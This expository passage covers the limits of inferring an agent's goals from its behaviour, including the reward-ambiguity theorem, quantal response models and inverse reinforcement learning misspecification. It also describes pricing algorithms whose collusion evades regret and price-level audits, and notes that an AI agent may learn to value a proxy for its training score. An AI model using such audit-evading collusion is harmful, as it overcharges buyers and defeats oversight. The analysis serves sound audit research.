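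Suppose a learner and a rival, both with zero costs, compete for a single buyer who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. The rival draws its price at random from fixed odds. The chance that its price is above x is 0.37/x for any x from 0.37 to just below 1, and it charges exactly 1 the remaining 37% of the time. If the learner charges x, it earns x × 0.37/x = 0.37 on average, at any price in that range. A slight change to the odds makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner then sells whenever the rival charges 1, and the rival sells the rest of the time, also earning about 0.37. The buyer pays 0.74 on average, although ordinary competition would push the price close to zero.

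Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that policies like these can form a Nash equilibrium when each seller chooses an algorithm, provided the learner has no calibrated regret. Like the sellers who feared a price war, the second seller would fail a regret audit even though it has no better policy. If it kept undercutting the learner, the learner would lower its own prices. But the second seller would not punish a price cut if it were made to face one.

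Sellers can also coordinate without raising overall price levels. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) constructs a profitable scheme in which each seller's prices, taken alone, have the same distribution as under competition. The sellers coordinate only in how their prices move together. A test based on price levels flags this scheme no more often than it flags honest sellers, and regret audits don't distinguish the two either.

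## An agent whose reward is entirely unknown

An auditor with a frozen pricing policy can find out what it would charge in any situation, but interprets those prices by assuming that the seller wants profit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that kind of assumption. Their observer knows an agent's complete policy but nothing about its reward (the usual reinforcement learning term for a payoff). They prove that the policy then doesn't rule out any reward.

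### Any reward fits any policy

A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner p is any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes the agent's decision rule, its beliefs and its mistakes. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, such a planner exists. The proof takes two lines:

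- Let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.
- Then p(R) = π, whatever R is.

More observations can't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three degenerate explanations that fit any policy. Take the agent from the first three games, which defected, hunted hare and chose T:

- *Indifferent planner, zero reward.* The planner returns these three choices for any reward function, and the agent's reward is always zero.
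- *Greedy planner, reward for doing what it did.* The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Defecting, hunting hare and choosing T each have a reward of 1, and every other action has a reward of 0.
- *Anti-greedy planner, the same reward negated.* The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The three chosen actions have a reward of −1, and the others 0.

The second explanation also shows why the observer can't identify the decision rule. If each chosen action gives a reward of 1 whatever the other player does, it is dominant, so every self-interested rule leads to it, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

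Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Here, though, the ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function. The helper can't rule out that reward function, because the agent's choices exclude none.

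### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably exclude the degenerate ones, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward turns a program for any planner and reward that fit the policy into a program for the policy. Adding a few more lines turns a program for the policy into a program for a degenerate explanation. If these additions together take at most c bits, every degenerate explanation is within c bits of the simplest explanation that fits.

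The shortest description of a chess program's moves may well be "search for moves that lead to checkmate". This description fits a planner whose reward is checkmate, but it also fits an indifferent planner, which returns the moves that a search for checkmate would find whatever the reward is. The description is short in both cases, so its length doesn't show which part of it is the agent's reward.

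Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that negates its reward function and then applies p. Negating twice changes nothing, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The two explanations have almost the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that parts of this argument are only semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true explanation could be the one-character program "0". They therefore consider only languages in which the conversions above are short, and leave it to intuition how short is short enough. Even a 10-bit difference between explanations could matter, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the shorter one is about 1,000 times as probable. The proof doesn't show which explanation would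 be shorter.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that degenerate explanations are close to the simplest, but only conjectures that the true explanation is not. The argument for the conjecture is based on human psychology. A full account of someone's biases has to include how strong each one is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple way to extract a person's goals from their behaviour. These reasons may not apply to an AI agent with a simple goal and a standard planning algorithm. For such an agent, the true explanation could be among the simplest, but so could the one that negates both the reward and the planner and predicts the same behaviour.

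### The same choices from opposite rewards

The T/B game shows what the negated twin means for an observer of games. Here are Row's original payoffs, u, beside their negatives:

| | u against L | u against R | −u against L | −u against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **B** | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the tester tells Row what Column will do, and Row picks B against L and T against R. A player who maximises u and a player who minimises −u would both choose this way. They also agree when Column's action is uncertain. If Column plays L with probability q, the maximiser picks B when 2q > 1 and the minimiser picks B when −2q < −1, which is the same condition.

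Removing actions doesn't separate them, because they make the same choice from every set of options. Each of the other rules also has a counterpart that makes the same choices with payoffs −u. A maxmin player with payoffs u picks T, whose worst payoff is 1. A player with payoffs −u who picks the action with the lowest *best* payoff also picks T, because its best payoff is −1 and B's is 0. But the two interpretations rank the outcomes for Row in opposite orders, so (B, L) is Row's best outcome under u and the worst under −u.

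### Noisy play with unrestricted errors

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to explain noisy play. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player adds a random error to each action's expected payoff and picks the action with the highest total. The expected payoffs are correct given how often the other players actually choose each action. The model fitted experimental data so well that Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed in 2004 that it replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark.

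Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a good fit in one game may be uninformative. If researchers can choose the distribution of the errors freely, the model fits any frequencies in which every action has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions, or if they may be correlated but must have the same distribution for every action.

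*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example with one player and two options, worth 1 and 2. Suppose the better option has no error, while the error on the worse option is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The errors average zero, but the player picks the worse option 90% of the time. A researcher can do the same in a game by calculating each player's expected payoffs from how often the opponents were observed choosing each action, then choosing errors that match that player's choices.

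Haile and colleagues add that when the payoffs are unknown, the choice frequencies from one game contain no information about them. The errors have the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, since either can account for whatever the payoffs leave unexplained.

### Restricting the errors

In practice, researchers usually assume *logit* errors, which make the probability of each action proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where a higher λ means less noise. Goeree and colleagues defended the theory with weaker conditions. They require that every action has some chance, that probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, that raising an action's expected payoff makes it more likely, and that actions with higher expected payoffs are played more often. They call the last condition monotonicity. They apply these conditions to a version of the game matching pennies:

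| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Down** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Up gives Row a higher expected payoff than Down if Column plays Left more than one sixth of the time. Left gives Column a higher expected payoff than Right if Row plays Up less than half the time. Monotonicity therefore requires Row to play Up at least half the time and Column to play Left between one sixth and one half of the time. Only a sixth of all possible combinations of frequencies satisfy both requirements, so data from this one game could easily refute the theory.

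The restriction also lets the observer learn about payoffs from the data. Suppose the observer doesn't know the payoff of 9, and sees Row play Up 70% of the time while Column plays Left 30% of the time. The missing payoff must be above 3.67 if Row favours the better action, and below 3.67 if Row favours the worse one. The observer can tell which only by assuming that Row is not what Goeree and colleagues call anti-rational.

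Monotonicity is plausible, but reasonable errors can violate it. In another of the paper's examples, three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and their errors are normally distributed with variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The worst option is chosen about 26% of the time (the paper's figure is about half) because its error is sometimes large, while the middle option is almost never chosen.

Restrictions can also exclude sensible behaviour. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, consider a player who chooses three actions 3%, 35% and 62% of the time, in increasing order of expected payoff. This player satisfies monotonicity, since they choose better actions more often. But if the payoff gap between the best and middle actions is larger than the gap between the middle and worst, no model that adds random errors to payoffs and satisfies monotonicity in every game can give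 the middle action a probability above one third. An observer using such a model would therefore reject the model for this player.

Haile and colleagues prefer to compare several games and assume that the errors have the same distribution in each. If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player must then choose that action at least as often as before. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) developed a more general test in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*. For two games, the change in each action's probability is multiplied by the change in its expected payoff, and the sum of these products must be at least zero. An earlier draft of the paper cautions that the test may also fail because players dislike risk, the errors change between games, or the data mix several equilibria.

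Even logit errors leave some ambiguity when the payoffs are unknown. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study zero-sum games in which the noise level, or temperature, is also unknown. An agent with a temperature of 1 picks the better of two actions 73% of the time if their expected payoffs differ by 1, and so does an agent with a temperature of 10 if they differ by 10. Virk and colleagues prove that the observer can recover both payoffs and temperature if the payoffs are a weighted sum of known features and the observer knows the overall size of the weights. The players must also choose some actions more often than others, and the equilibrium must provide enough independent equations to determine the weights.

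If the observer is wrong about the overall size of the payoffs, the method still finds the features' relative importance. But its equations would also hold if the signs of the payoffs and the temperature were both reversed, which would describe a player who favours the worse actions in a game with the opposite payoffs. Only the requirement that the temperature be positive rules out this second solution.

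### What has to come from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that can't be derived from observations. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

Kashaev and Salcedo's test escapes the theorem by making assumptions of this kind. Suppose an agent enters more often as its own payoff shifter rises, and its t statistic is −1, which the test reads as a loss of 1 when its rival enters. The degenerate explanations fit this behaviour too, and each conflicts with a different assumption:

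| Explanation | What the agent wants | Assumption that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Every admissible rule responds to payoffs |
| Greedy planner | To do what it does at each setting of both shifters | The rival's shifter does not affect the agent's payoffs |
| Minimiser of the negated payoffs | A low shifter of its own, and company when it enters | Every admissible rule favours higher payoffs |

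The observer can't verify the last column by watching more choices, because all three explanations match every choice the agent would make. Knowing how a shifter affects the agent can replace the last assumption. If the observer knows that a higher shifter makes entry better for the agent, a minimiser would enter less often as the shifter rose, so the observer could use the data to rule out a minimiser. For a firm, this knowledge is easy to justify, since lower costs mean higher profits.

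For an AI agent, the tester might rely on the training record. If training made high-scoring actions more likely, the tester can reasonably expect the agent to prefer a higher score to a lower one. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about firms because the agent may have learned to value something that merely accompanied a high score in training.

### Learning the planner from examples

Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, usually assumes a planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead. They first assumed that the agent uses the same planner across many similar tasks. This alone doesn't avoid the theorem, because an agent that maximises its reward in every task is indistinguishable from one that minimises the negated reward in every task.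 They therefore added one of two further assumptions, either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward in some of the tasks.

They tested both versions on simulated agents that moved through mazes towards rewarding squares. Some agents were optimal and others had biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and half of them also chose noisily. A neural network learned the planner. The researchers then calculated how much of the available reward someone would obtain by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function:

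| Assumption about the planner | Reward obtained |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily optimal | 79.7% |
| Learned, with known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6% |

The version with neither aid inferred almost useless rewards but predicted actions well. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner and 62% for the one with known rewards. Accurate prediction, even in new mazes, is therefore no evidence that an observer has found the agent's reward.

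The other results are less clear. Most of the simulated agents were close to optimal, so the assumption that helped was largely true by design. The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For an optimal agent, learning the planner from known rewards recovered 87% of the available reward, compared with 98% for an exact planning algorithm. But the exact algorithm recovered only 9% when the agent was noisy.

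When the observer knows the planner, a bias can help reveal the agent's reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever its reward function, so the observer can't tell from its choice which of two prizes it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which shows the observer its preference.

### The cost of assuming the wrong planner

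Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about the planner still let an observer draw correct conclusions about the reward. If the observer assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, any error in that assumption can make the conclusions wrong. Assuming *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are more likely according to the logit formula, is much safer if the observer only needs to know which policies are best for the agent. The conclusions are then correct for any agent that gives every action some chance and the best action the highest. But if the observer needs the agent's full ranking of policies, the assumption can be wrong only about the temperature.

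None of the standard models guarantees a correct answer if the observer is wrong about how actions change the situation or how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one, however small the mistake. They had earlier expected small mistakes of this kind to do little harm.

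Very different reward functions can lead to the same policy. For example, we can assign each situation s a bonus Φ(s) and add γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward at each step, where γ is the weight on the next step's reward. Over a long sequence the bonuses cancel, because each one added when the agent arrives in a situation is subtracted on the next step. An agent with this γ therefore behaves the same with or without them.

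If the observer believes γ is 0.91 when it is really 0.90, the bonuses in the observer's reward function no longer cancel, and arriving in a situation is worth an extra 0.01 × Φ. If Φ is 1,000 for one situation, that extra is 10, which could outweigh all the true rewards. This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible reward functions may exclude it. The observer would then need a reason to believe that the true reward function is within those limits.

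Small errors in measuring the policy can be just as damaging. Suppose an agent with a temperature of 1 prefers one action by a payoff difference of 0.01. It picks that action 50.25% of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. Telling them apart with a margin of two standard errors takes about 160,000 observed choices. If the observer gets the preference backwards and builds a system to maximize the inferred reward, that system will always choose the action the agent likes less.

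Watching an agent in several environments can remove some of the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that if the effects of actions vary enough between environments, an inferred reward function will transfer to new environments even if the observer hasn't fully identified the true reward. But a minimiser of the negated reward would still make the same choices as the agent in every environment, so the observer also needs an assumption about the planner.

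Another approach is to predict what the agent might do without settling on one explanation of its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats both the agent's reward and its model of the world as unknown. It examines which actions remain possible in a new situation, given the agent's behaviour so far.
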